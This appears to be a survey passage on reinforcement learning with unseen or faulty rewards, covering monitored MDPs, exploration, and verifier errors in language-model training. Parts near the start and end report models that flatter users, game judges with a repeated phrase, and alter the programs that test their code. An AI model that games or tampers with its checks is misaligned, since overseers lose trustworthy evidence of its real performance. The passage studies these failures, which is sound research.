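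OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave the ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

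## What should a learner do when it sees no reward?

A teacher can also be absent. If the cleaning robot spills water on the floor while the tenant is out, it gets no score, but the spill is as bad as if she had been watching. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* to argue that the true reward still exists and still counts when the learner can't see it.

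### Why a blank isn't a zero

Recording a missing reward as 0 can make good work look bad, as when the dirt sensor's battery dies. If some rewards are negative, the 0 can also make bad work look harmless.

In one of Parisi and colleagues' examples, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. On each move, it can choose whether to see its reward, at no charge. An agent that counts blanks as 0 can make its total look better by looking only when the reward is positive:

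| Round trip | Rewards | True total | Total if the agent looks only at gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | +2 and −10 | −8 | 2 |
| Between B and C | +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent will therefore choose the trip that loses 8 points.

Ignoring blanks is safer, but it works only if they are unrelated to how well the learner did. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen 100 times and does a good job 50 times. The tenant gives a 1 for a good job and a 0 for a bad one, but she scores 80% of the good jobs and only 20% of the bad ones. The robot receives 40 ones, 10 zeros and 50 blanks. Ignoring the blanks gives an average of 0.8, and counting them as zeros gives 0.4, while the true average is 0.5. If the bathroom has a true average of 0.7 and the tenant always scores it, a robot that ignores blanks will wrongly prefer the kitchen, and it will become more certain of this as it receives more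 scores.

If the robot knew how often the tenant scores each kind of job, it could correct the average. Each 1 would stand for 1/0.8 = 1.25 jobs and each 0 for 1/0.2 = 5 jobs, which gives 50 good jobs and 50 bad ones. But the robot can't work out those rates from the scores. If 80 of the 100 jobs were good and the tenant scored half of each kind, the robot would also receive 40 ones, 10 zeros and 50 blanks. Someone has to inspect some of the unscored jobs to tell the two cases apart.

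### Monitored decision processes

Parisi and colleagues model missing rewards with a monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, which has two parts:

- **The environment** is the ordinary task, with its own states and actions. Every action earns a true reward.
- **The monitor** determines what the learner sees of that reward. It has its own states (such as on and off), actions (such as asking for a score) and rewards, which are often costs.

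At each step, the learner chooses one action for each part. It then receives the monitor's reward and an observed reward, which can be a number or a blank, written ⊥. Its goal is to maximize the sum of the monitor's rewards and the true rewards, including true rewards it never sees.

The monitor can change the reward the learner sees but not the reward it earns. A robot that loses points for a spill while the tenant is watching can therefore conclude that it loses just as many points for the same spill when she is out.

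Parisi and colleagues tested several ways for a learner to treat steps where it sees no reward, using a grid of nine squares. The learner earned 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 10 points for stepping on a penalty square and 0.2 for seeing a reward. The best policy was to avoid the penalty squares and never choose to see a reward.

| Treatment of a blank | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
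| Count it as 0 | Cross penalty squares without looking, and pay to see the reward at the goal |
| Skip the update | Reach the goal, but pay for monitoring at every step |
| Fill in the average reward seen earlier for that state and action | Follow the best policy |

The third method uses a table of average observed rewards as its reward model. Parisi and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if the learner explores enough, can get from any situation to any other, and can see every true reward in at least some situations, and if the monitor never shows a false reward. It still learns more slowly than an agent that always sees the rewards, which learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

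A tenant who scores good jobs more often than bad ones can meet those conditions. Her scores are never false and every room gets some, but the kitchen's average in the table would settle at 0.8 instead of 0.5. The method also needs missing scores to be unrelated to how well a particular attempt went.

### The button an optimist never presses

Even with a good way to estimate missing rewards, the learner has to see some rewards first. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that optimistic exploration, a standard method, can fail to reveal them. This method starts with a high estimate for every untried action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the estimate falls and the learner tries something else.

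In one example, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which loses it points. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can't know this until it has pressed the button at least once.

To put numbers on this, suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1, and the agent initially expects 10 from each. Monitoring costs 1 point, the coins are one and five steps away, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9:

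| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 9.0 | 0.09 |
| Take the right coin | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| Press the button, then take the right coin | 4.9 at most | −0.41 at most |

The agent takes the left coin and gets a blank, so its estimate stays at 10 and it takes the left coin again. It never presses the button, because that always looks worse than taking a coin directly.

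Posterior sampling, another common strategy, picks a possible world at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for that world. It fails for a similar reason. The coins have known values in each possible world, so the best policy for that world doesn't waste points on pressing the button, which is useful only to an agent that accounts for its own uncertainty.

In bandit theory, this problem is known as partial monitoring. A learner tries to maximize payoffs it may not see exactly. It might see the payoffs of only some options, or learn only that a payoff fell within some range. An option with a poor payoff can then be worth choosing for what it reveals about the others. Parisi and colleagues note that Lattimore and Szepesvári had already argued against optimism in such problems.

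### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to explore according to how often the agent has tried each action, whatever it expects to earn. At each step t, their method works as follows:

1. It finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often, and makes this the goal. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent doesn't switch goals halfway.
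2. It divides log t by the number of times the agent has tried the goal.
3. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has tried some combination fewer than 7 times. By step 1,000,000, that number has risen only to 14, so the agent spends less and less of its time exploring.

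To reach its goals quickly, the agent learns a separate set of estimates for each combination, predicting how often and how soon it will reach that combination. It learns these from an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the combination and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward, so blanks don't affect its ability to explore. In the corridor, the combinations include pressing the button and taking each coin with monitoring on, so the agent eventually sees what both coins are worth.

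The method tries every combination infinitely often, while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero. Parisi and colleagues prove this, assuming that the agent can reach any goal within a limited number of steps on average. With 50 combinations, a limit of 20 steps and a threshold of 1, their bound caps exploration at an average of 13% of the first 100,000 steps and 1.5% of the first million.

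The researchers tested the method on small grids with five kinds of monitor. One hid nonzero rewards half the time, another subtracted 0.2 points per request, and the hardest required a correct sequence of penalized actions before it showed any rewards. The method was the only one of six to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs on every combination of grid and monitor. All six used a reward model to estimate unseen rewards, so the advantage came from exploration. Simple optimism worked best when rewards were always visible and actions had predictable results, as the researchers expected, but it failed when half of the nonzero rewards were randomly hidden.

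### When some rewards can never be seen

The guarantees so far require every reward to be visible somewhere. If the tenant never enters the attic and the attic has no sensor, the robot can't learn the reward for cleaning it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) call such a problem unsolvable, because worlds with different best policies can look identical to the learner.

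They aim instead for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward that can never be seen has the lowest possible value. In their example, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which, so the minimax-optimal choice is to go up.

This rule can be too cautious. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. Going left then has the higher expected reward if the chance of treasure is above about 92%. An agent with good evidence that the chance is that high would do better to go left, but its rewards can't supply that evidence. The rule also depends on the lowest reward the designer considers possible. If the worst outcome on the left were worth 0.2, the agent would go left.

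Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm builds a model of the environment and the monitor, and plans with it. It has to be optimistic enough to look for rewards and pessimistic enough to give up on those it can't see:

1. It estimates the average rewards and the chances of moving between states, and adds a bonus to each estimate for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For the true reward, only occasions when the agent saw a number count.
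2. If the agent has never seen a particular reward, the algorithm assumes the lowest possible value. An ordinary bonus would never shrink, so the agent would keep going back forever.
3. In some episodes, the agent ignores what it could earn and goes looking for rewards it has never seen. Without these episodes, the pessimism in step 2 would stop it from looking.

In the third step, the algorithm must guess how likely the agent is to see a reward after n blanks in a row. It uses an upper limit of 1 − e^(−c/n), where c sets the level of confidence. When c is 3, the limit is 95% after one blank, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent has less and less reason to keep looking. In the practical version, the number of these episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

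Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the agent follows a nearly minimax-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. Their bound on that number is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor works 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as for one that always works. They also show that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence in a simpler bandit problem.

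In Kazemipour and colleagues' main test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding a snake and several squares whose rewards were always hidden. The new algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy, even with a monitor that worked only 5% of the time. The 2024 method kept visiting the squares with hidden rewards because its reward model never replaced the random values it started with for them. They acknowledge that starting with pessimistic values would fix this in the long run. Those squares were also worth −10, the lowest possible reward, so assuming the worst happened to be correct. The test doesn't show how much the agent would lose if such squares were valuable.

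The new algorithm outperformed the 2024 method on 43 of 48 other combinations of task and monitor, and did about equally well on the remaining five. In the 5% test, telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps it needed by 30%.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

A learner can use what it knows about similar cases to estimate an unseen reward, but it ignores that knowledge if it always assumes the worst. If mopping works well in the kitchen, it probably works in an unmonitored bathroom too. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table of average rewards with a neural network, which can make this kind of estimate.

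A simulated robot watered plants in a room of 100 squares. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. A learner that assumed the worst about unseen rewards would stay out of the right half and let the plants there dry up. A robot with a neural network watered plants about equally well in both halves. The network's squared error was 0.4% higher in the right half than in the left.

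Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the unmonitored half only, and the robot lost a point whenever it watered one. The rewards it saw didn't reveal this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization. The ratio of the network's error in the unmonitored half to its error in the monitored half rose to more than 2 billion, probably in large part because the error in the monitored half was almost zero.

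To make the robot more cautious, one method trains 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The method repeatedly draws ten networks at random and improves the policy according to the k most pessimistic.

In this test, the monitored half had both ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had new kinds of plant. The table uses results from an earlier version of the paper, by Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), and shows waterings per episode in the unmonitored half. The last column covers the new kind that the robot with one network watered most:

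| Basis for the policy | Ordinary plants | New kind of plant |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.13 | 4.01 |
| All ten networks | 5.45 | 1.23 |
| The five most pessimistic | 4.83 | 0.82 |
| The single most pessimistic | 4.77 | 0.75 |

Most of the reduction came from using ten networks instead of one, before any pessimism was added. The figure of 4.01 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. In this test the robot had seen the penalty for watering a cactus, so the result doesn't show whether the method would have saved the cacti in the previous test. If every network had made the same wrong guess about cacti, even the most pessimistic would have recommended watering them.

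### When is a check worth its price?

Sometimes the learner can pay to find out what a reward is. Suppose the robot can wash a floor with water, which is always worth 0.5, or with a new detergent, which is always worth 1 if it suits the floor and 0 if it doesn't. The robot estimates a 0.4 chance that the detergent suits the floor. It can't see the result of its own washing, but the tenant can test the detergent for a fee.

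Without a test, the robot should use water, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. With a perfect test, it uses the detergent in the 40% of cases where it works and water in the rest:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

Now suppose the test is right 80% of the time. It correctly approves the detergent in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases and wrongly approves it in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. In the remaining 56%, the robot uses water:

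0.32 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.6

The robot pays for the test once but benefits every time it washes the floor afterwards, so the test is worth the gain per use multiplied by the number of later uses:

| How often the test is right | Expected reward per use | Gain per use | Uses needed to recover a fee of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

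A test that is right 60% of the time provides some information, but it is worthless here. An approval raises the chance that the detergent works from 40% to 50%, which only makes it as good as water. A check has value only if its result could lead the learner to make a better choice.

The multiplication also assumes that the answer stays true from one wash to the next. If the detergent worked in a random 40% of washes, each test would help with only one wash, and even a perfect test would be worth no more than 0.2.

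### Paying for each reward

In active reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward for an action only if it takes that action and gives up a fixed number of points. This is a simple kind of Mon-MDP in which a request to see the reward always reveals it. To check the detergent this way, the robot would have to wash the floor with it once, losing 0.1 points on average in addition to the points it gives up for the request.

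In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) call the long-term value of reward information the central question in this setting. They note that calculating this value exactly is intractable even in bandit problems, so they propose and test approximate rules.

In the detergent example, one test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, but two independent ones can be worth running. The probability that the detergent works and passes both tests is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144, and the probability that it doesn't work but still passes both is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. If the robot uses the detergent only when it passes both tests, it gains 0.144 − 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.024 per use. A robot that valued one test at a time would never run the first. To find the exact value of testing, the learner has to consider every sequence of checks and results, and the number of sequences grows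 very quickly.

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to a decision process in which the learner's beliefs are part of the state. Accepting a penalty to see a reward is then an ordinary action that changes those beliefs, and the learner can estimate that action's value by simulating possible futures. In their Early Fork example, every reward affects the value of the choices at the starting state, so the learner should accept the penalties to see all of them.

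## What happens when language models are trained with faulty verifiers?

Getting a true reward for every response is rarely practical when training a language model. Even Egashira and colleagues' small arithmetic experiments needed scores for 128,000 responses per training run. Trainers therefore use cheap automatic verifiers and accept that some scores will be wrong.

### How often verifiers are wrong

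Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for three common kinds of verifier: programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, unit tests that run a program and check its output, and language models that act as judges.

Answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. On math problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the checker's settings. When one audit gave four configurations of common math checkers the same rewritten but equivalent answers, the strictest accepted 54% and the most lenient accepted 95%.

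Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every case. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs for models to fix, a program that searched for loopholes found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. An ordinary wrong fix is much less likely to pass than one designed to, so 28.5% isn't the tests' false positive rate. Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. When language models wrote new tests to close the loopholes, 62% of those tests rejected a correct fix.

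Formal proofs have a similar weakness. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, although one reward model rejected 39% of right math answers. Llama-3-70B accepted certain short responses with no real content 81% of the time on average, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o.

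Almost all of these figures come from fixed collections of responses. In training, the responses change as the policy improves, and the error rates can change with them. In one study, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

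### Random errors and the threshold at J = 0

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether random verifier errors only slow training or also change where it ends. It compares GRPO to natural selection because responses that score above their group's average become more common.

Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong response to a particular prompt. The average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Rad and colleagues show that p then changes as follows:

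rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the step size. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. GRPO needs both right and wrong responses to compare, and a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to move. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction:

- When J is above 0, wrong responses die out and accuracy approaches 100%.
- When J is 0, accuracy drifts without a systematic direction.
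- When J is below 0, wrong responses take over and accuracy falls towards zero.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and added random errors to the verifier. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

According to the formula, a verifier with any positive J eventually produces the same accuracy as a perfect one. But the delay is much longer at the end of training than at the start. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, the formula gives these training times:

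| Improvement in accuracy | Training time compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% | 1.7 times as long |
| From 80% to 99% | 4.7 times as long |

With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the model approaches 100% accuracy, so GRPO amplifies what the model learns from its few remaining mistakes. A verifier with false negatives still rejects many correct responses, which keeps σ large and prevents this amplification.

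J also doesn't fully determine the speed of learning. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments, at a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier. A possible reason is that, under the formula, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do on hard problems. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, a verifier with a 70% false negative rate and no false positives gives 51% of the normal learning speed, while one with a 70% false positive rate and no false negatives gives 28%. The two figures swap on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time.

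### When random errors lower the final score

Trainers stop after a limited number of steps, so a delay in learning can lower the final score. With a KL penalty, the loss can also be permanent. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J.

The loss in performance varies widely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the scores for some of the questions. With scores reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. At 50%, where J is 0, the model didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

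How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In another experiment in the survey, reversing all the scores in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is how GRPO treats groups in which every response is wrong. Reversing all 16 scores in such a group leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Reversing only one gives that wrong response an advantage of +3.9, which strongly reinforces it.

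Many real errors are also systematic rather than random. For example, a rule-based checker with a wrong answer in its key makes the same mistake every time it scores that question.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A wrong key can make J negative for a single question even if the verifier's average J is positive. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%:

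| Answer in the key | Right responses that pass | Wrong responses that pass | J for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| The model's common wrong answer | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |
| An answer the model never gives | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the answer key is right for half the questions and gives the common wrong answer for the other half, the average J is 0.25. The corrections for known error rates treat every question as if it had that average J, so they can rescale the updates but can't reverse the ones that push in the wrong direction.

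Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied faulty answer keys after several papers had reported that training on wrong answers did little harm. In one of those papers, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a math dataset whose key supposedly contained only wrong answers, and it scored within 5 points of a model trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker hadn't recognized an equivalent form.

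They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, and used a checking program and a second GPT-5 model to compare the supposedly wrong answers with that list. They removed the 16.4% that were actually correct. Finally, they checked 100 of the judgments by hand and found no errors, so the error rate is probably below about 3%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse when trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers than when trained on right ones, scoring 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on problems from the AIME contest and 8.5 lower on those from the AMC contest. The average drop grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

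The wrong answers came from the model itself, so they were easy for it to reproduce. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with right answers, while its responses became shorter and less varied. It still did better than the untrained model when it had one attempt at each problem, but worse when it had several. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format, so most of its gain may have come from learning the format.

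Random numbers in the key did more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A model's answer will seldom match a random number in the key, but whenever it does, training rewards a wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang also tried five alternatives to plain GRPO with half the answers in the key wrong. These included Dr. GRPO and the forward correction, which they gave the true error rates. None improved on GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with a clean key.

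Human mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its examples by hand and had to correct 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separate set that others had already corrected. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either.

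### Why some models tolerate wrong answers better

A model's earlier training affects how well it copes with wrong answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced a share of the right answers in the key with each model's most common wrong answer. Most models did about as well with 30% of the answers replaced as with none. Beyond that, they differed:

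| Model and subject | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen on math and science | Still improved at 70% |
| Llama on math and science | Got worse results from 50% |
| Qwen on graph puzzles | Got worse results from 50% |

Zhu and Kang's results don't necessarily conflict with this, because a loss of 1.5 points at 10% is small enough to count as "about as well". Rahman and colleagues also don't report checking by hand whether the replacement answers were wrong. If some were correct, the share of wrong answers was lower than stated.

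They attribute the difference to pretraining. The math version of Qwen was trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text, while graph puzzles are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward on math rose about equally fast whether it was rewarded for right or wrong answers, which suggests that it was memorizing them. Its reasoning often didn't support its final answer, even when the answer was correct.

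To test this explanation, the researchers trained a small Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then on worked examples of reasoning. The model then improved in RLVR even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Without the additional text, the worked examples made no meaningful difference at that level of noise. The experiment is evidence that pretraining matters, but it covers only one model and one subject.

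### Replacing wrong answers during training

If adjusting the updates doesn't help, another option is to correct the wrong answers in the answer key. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose using the model's own answers to do this, a method called online label refinement.

They distinguish active labels, wrong answers that the model sometimes gives, from inactive labels, wrong answers that it never gives. In the answer-key example, J is negative for an active label and zero for an inactive one. An inactive label therefore wastes the responses to its question but doesn't teach the model a mistake.

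The method relies on a pattern that Yang and colleagues observed early in training. The model improved almost as quickly on mislabeled questions as on the others, probably because skills learned from correct labels carried over. It fell behind on the mislabeled questions only later.

After five passes through the data, the method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

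1. The share of responses that give the most common answer has been rising fast enough. If this share was 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 60% over five passes, it rose by an average of 7.5 points per pass, which is above the threshold of 5.
2. The current most common answer is also the one that was most common in the largest number of earlier passes.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 math problems. The table shows its average score on six math benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 24.8.

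| Share of wrong labels | Active, GRPO | Active, with refinement | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 41.9 | 36.1 | 44.9 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| 90% | 21.7 | 25.1 | 36.2 | 37.4 |

Refinement helped in all ten comparisons. With half the labels wrong, it also beat a method that used the model's majority answer instead of the labels and scored 36.9. But as the share of wrong labels rises, the gains for active labels fall from 5.8 points to 1.7, then rise to 6.4. Nothing in the method explains the dip, so chance probably has a large effect on individual results.

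The method also needs the right answer to become the most common one. In the 50% active test, more than 90% of the answers it adopted were correct. But the method's proof assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. If the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its majority answer will confirm the wrong label. With 90% active labels, refinement did little more than return the model to its starting score.

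### Delay, plateau and collapse

A wrong answer in the key affects one question, but other systematic errors reward the same habit on every question, which makes them much easier to exploit. Egashira and colleagues built several such errors into the verifier for their arithmetic problems. With a perfect verifier, both models they trained improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost no response passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the false negative rate fell quickly. But if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model can't avoid the error and can't learn from that subject.

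Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50 of 500. Nearly every response then passed, so the advantages shrank to zero and accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

Another experiment used verifiers that accepted any response containing a particular word. Accuracy plateaued at 64% with one word and collapsed to below 1% with another, compared with 86% for a perfect verifier. The models adopted the style of response that normally goes with the rewarded word, rather than simply inserting it into their usual responses. The first word tended to come with sound working, and the second with an invented result.

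To predict which outcome a word or phrase will cause, the researchers define its conditional advantage. They score a sample of responses with a perfect verifier, calculate each response's advantage, and average the advantages of those that contain the phrase. If the average is positive, responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others. Repeating the experiment with many short phrases showed the following pattern:

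| Phrase at the start of training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Often spreads along with correct answers, then plateau | Usually fades and does little harm |

The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts 2% of wrong ones because they contain a certain phrase. Its J is 0.98. If the model eventually includes the phrase in every response, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0, even though the verifier has not changed.

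In one comparison, a lower initial error rate even led to a worse result. One version of the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and the other accepted only those on one side. The one-sided version initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but accuracy ended up lower, probably because it taught the models to overshoot or undershoot systematically.

Using a perfect verifier on some steps can limit the damage. With one on every tenth step, models that would have plateaued improved after a delay, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit. This did little further harm, because once every response had the habit, the faulty verifier scored them all the same and only the perfect verifier still affected training.

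Real verifiers can cause the same failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained with a language model as its judge and came to give the same meaningless phrase in 94% of its responses. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. Some models have also learned to alter the program that tests their code. In one study, two of eight models did so, and their true performance stopped improving. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained such tampering, and two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The true performance of those two collapsed.

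### When leaky tests do little harm

Systematic false positives don't always lead to a plateau or collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Zhang rewarded one version of each model using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 100 additional tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criteria for success before the results were known.

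The original tests produced many undeserved rewards. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task to identify leaky tests, which accepted programs that the additional tests rejected. On tasks with leaky tests, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. The additional tests also contained mistakes, and a detailed audit of one model's programs found that only about half of these failing programs were clearly wrong.

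The additional, leaky tests raised the average training reward by 8.4 points but had little effect on ability. On new tasks, the model trained with them did only 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. This met the preregistered criterion of a difference of less than 1.5 points, and two other model families also met it.

The models didn't learn to exploit the tests. The share of rewards that went to false positives didn't grow during training, even in a longer run of 800 steps, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. A likely reason the models didn't learn to exploit the tests is that each leaky test accepts different wrong programs, so no single habit earns a reward on every task, as one did in the arithmetic experiments.

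The result doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless in general. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find loopholes that they couldn't. Training with either set of tests also improved the main model by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

The sampling before training predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives (rank correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks removes about half of the undeserved rewards.

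### Why random rewards can seem to work

Some models have improved even when their rewards did not depend on their answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so according to Rad and colleagues' formula the model should only have drifted. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

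Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations:

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of each token, typically 20% in either direction. If the model already chooses a token with a probability of 0.9, an increase can never reach the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a decrease reaches it at 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off only the large decreases, so the model's existing habits grow stronger. One of this Qwen model's habits is to reason in the style of computer code, which tends to produce right answers.

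The model may have seen the test problems during pretraining, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

A third group of researchers argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. They found that some models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards, and they suggest that strong models benefit in general.

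More than one of these explanations could be right. For example, clipping might strengthen a model's tendency to recall memorized solutions. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so they don't settle how much each factor contributes.

The dispute affects how far to trust other results on noisy rewards. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. If a Qwen model does well on an old benchmark despite a faulty verifier, the verifier may have contributed very little. Zhu and Kang's comparison with a reward for format alone helps expose such cases, as do tests on problems newer than the model.

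### Checking the problems in self-play

In self-play, a language model invents its own problems and learns by solving them, so the problems can be faulty as well as the scores. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to invent short Python programs and predict what they would print. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training data only if it worked and printed the same thing both times.

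The researchers compared two rewards for the predictions. One checked them against the program's real output, and the other measured how well the model's answers agreed with each other. They repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language in which every program has exactly one possible output. The table shows accuracy on new problems, with the same reward for inventing problems throughout:

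| Reward for the prediction | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | n/a | 14% | 53% |
| Matches the real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Matches the real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Matches the model's other answers | On | 67% | 63% |
| Matches the model's other answers | Off | 0.2% | 38% |

With the filter on, the choice of reward made little difference. Without it, even the reward that checked predictions against the real output failed in Python, because the model filled its training data with programs whose output varied between runs. A prediction could be right on one run and wrong on the next. In the simple language, where output can't vary this way, accuracy under the same reward stayed close to its starting level.

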